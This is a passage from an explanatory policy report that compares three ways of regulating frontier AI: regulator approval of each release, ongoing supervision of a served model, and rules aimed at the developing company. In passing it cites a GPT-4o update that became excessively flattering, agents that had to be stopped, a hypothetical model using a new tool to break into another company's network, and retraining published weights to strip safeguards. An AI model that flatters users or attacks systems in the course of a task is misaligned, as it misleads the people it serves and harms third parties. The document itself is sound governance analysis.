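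If the model then used its new tool to break into another company's network in April, EU rules would give the developer five days to report the breach after discovering that its model was involved. California and New York would require a report only if the breach met their narrower definitions. The voluntary federal scheme would impose no duty.

### Should a regulator approve each release?

The rules in force leave the release decision to the company. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes moving that decision to regulators in stages. Developers would first share their safety tests, independent bodies would then run their own, and regulators would finally decide whether to authorise potentially high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator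 could demand more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. To encourage companies to take part, Belfield would make their access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on participation.

Authorisation would prevent a chief executive under commercial pressure from accepting the remaining risk alone, which was the weakness common to the developers' own gates in 2026. It is also the only one of the three approaches that would reliably require an outside decision before irreversible harm could occur. Belfield compares AI with industries such as pharmaceuticals, where governments already regulate products that could be unsafe or misused.

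A drug approved in January contains the same ingredients in March, while a served model may have new weights, a looser classifier and a new tool. If approval covers only the January version of the model, it soon applies to a product that nobody is using. If every material change needs approval, the regulator also delays repairs. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI restored an older version in about a day, and it would have been wrong to keep the flattering version running while a regulator reviewed an application. A sensible law could let developers tighten safeguards or return to an approved version without waiting, and require approval only for changes that add risk, though someone would still have to decide which changes those are.

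Besides authorisation at release, Belfield proposes risk assessments before large training runs, tests during training, and oversight after deployment. These additions would help with harm inside the company, which a permit to release cannot prevent. They would also make authorisation one part of a much larger system of supervision.

### Supervising the service

A second approach is to hold the developer responsible for the service as long as it runs. The EU's rules are the closest existing example, because they combine a decision before release with monitoring, incident reports and new assessments after changes. This fits a served model better than a single permit does, because a regulator can respond to evidence from actual use and the developer can make corrections quickly.

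The regulator depends on the company it supervises for most of its information. The developer decides whether a change is material, chooses much of the monitoring and is usually the first to know that its model was involved in an incident. A duty to report serious incidents would not have led OpenAI to stop its agents in June, because its staff had not recognised the danger. A regulator that relied on published material, without the examples METR saw, could also have overrated Anthropic's monitoring.

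The AI Office can test models itself and demand documents, but it needs staff who know what to ask for. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not raise the threshold or focus on the leading companies, its experts could spend their time reading reports on models that no longer pose unusual risks.

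Even an excellent supervisor would act too late against irreversible harms, such as a biological attack. Continuing supervision therefore needs to be combined with a strict decision before release for such harms. The EU's Code includes this decision but leaves it to the provider.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply rules to a company based on its characteristics, such as high spending on AI research and development, instead of whether each model passes a computing threshold. The rules would cover how the company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its weights, tests its models and uses them internally.

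Regulating the company rather than each model avoids many of the disputes in the example. A regulator can ask whether the company manages its risks properly without first deciding whether a new tool creates a substantially modified model. This approach also suits the Hugging Face breach, which began with weak isolation, missed warnings and an unmonitored test inside one company. A spending threshold would cover a laboratory with no customers, which a revenue threshold might miss. California and New York have partly adopted this approach. Their heaviest duties fall on companies above a certain revenue, but they still use computing power to decide which models are covered.

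A rule based on spending is weakest where dangerous capability spreads beyond the companies that paid to create it. A small firm could distil a leading model, or retrain published weights to remove their safeguards, while spending far less than the threshold. Its model might be more dangerous in practice than a better-guarded one from a large developer. Lowering the threshold would burden many harmless start-ups, which the rule is meant to avoid.

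A well-run company can also make a bad release. A regulator that examined only OpenAI's general procedures before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have been satisfied with them. Rules for the company can require competent staff, secure systems and honest reporting, but somebody still has to decide whether to release a particular model, with particular safeguards, to particular users.
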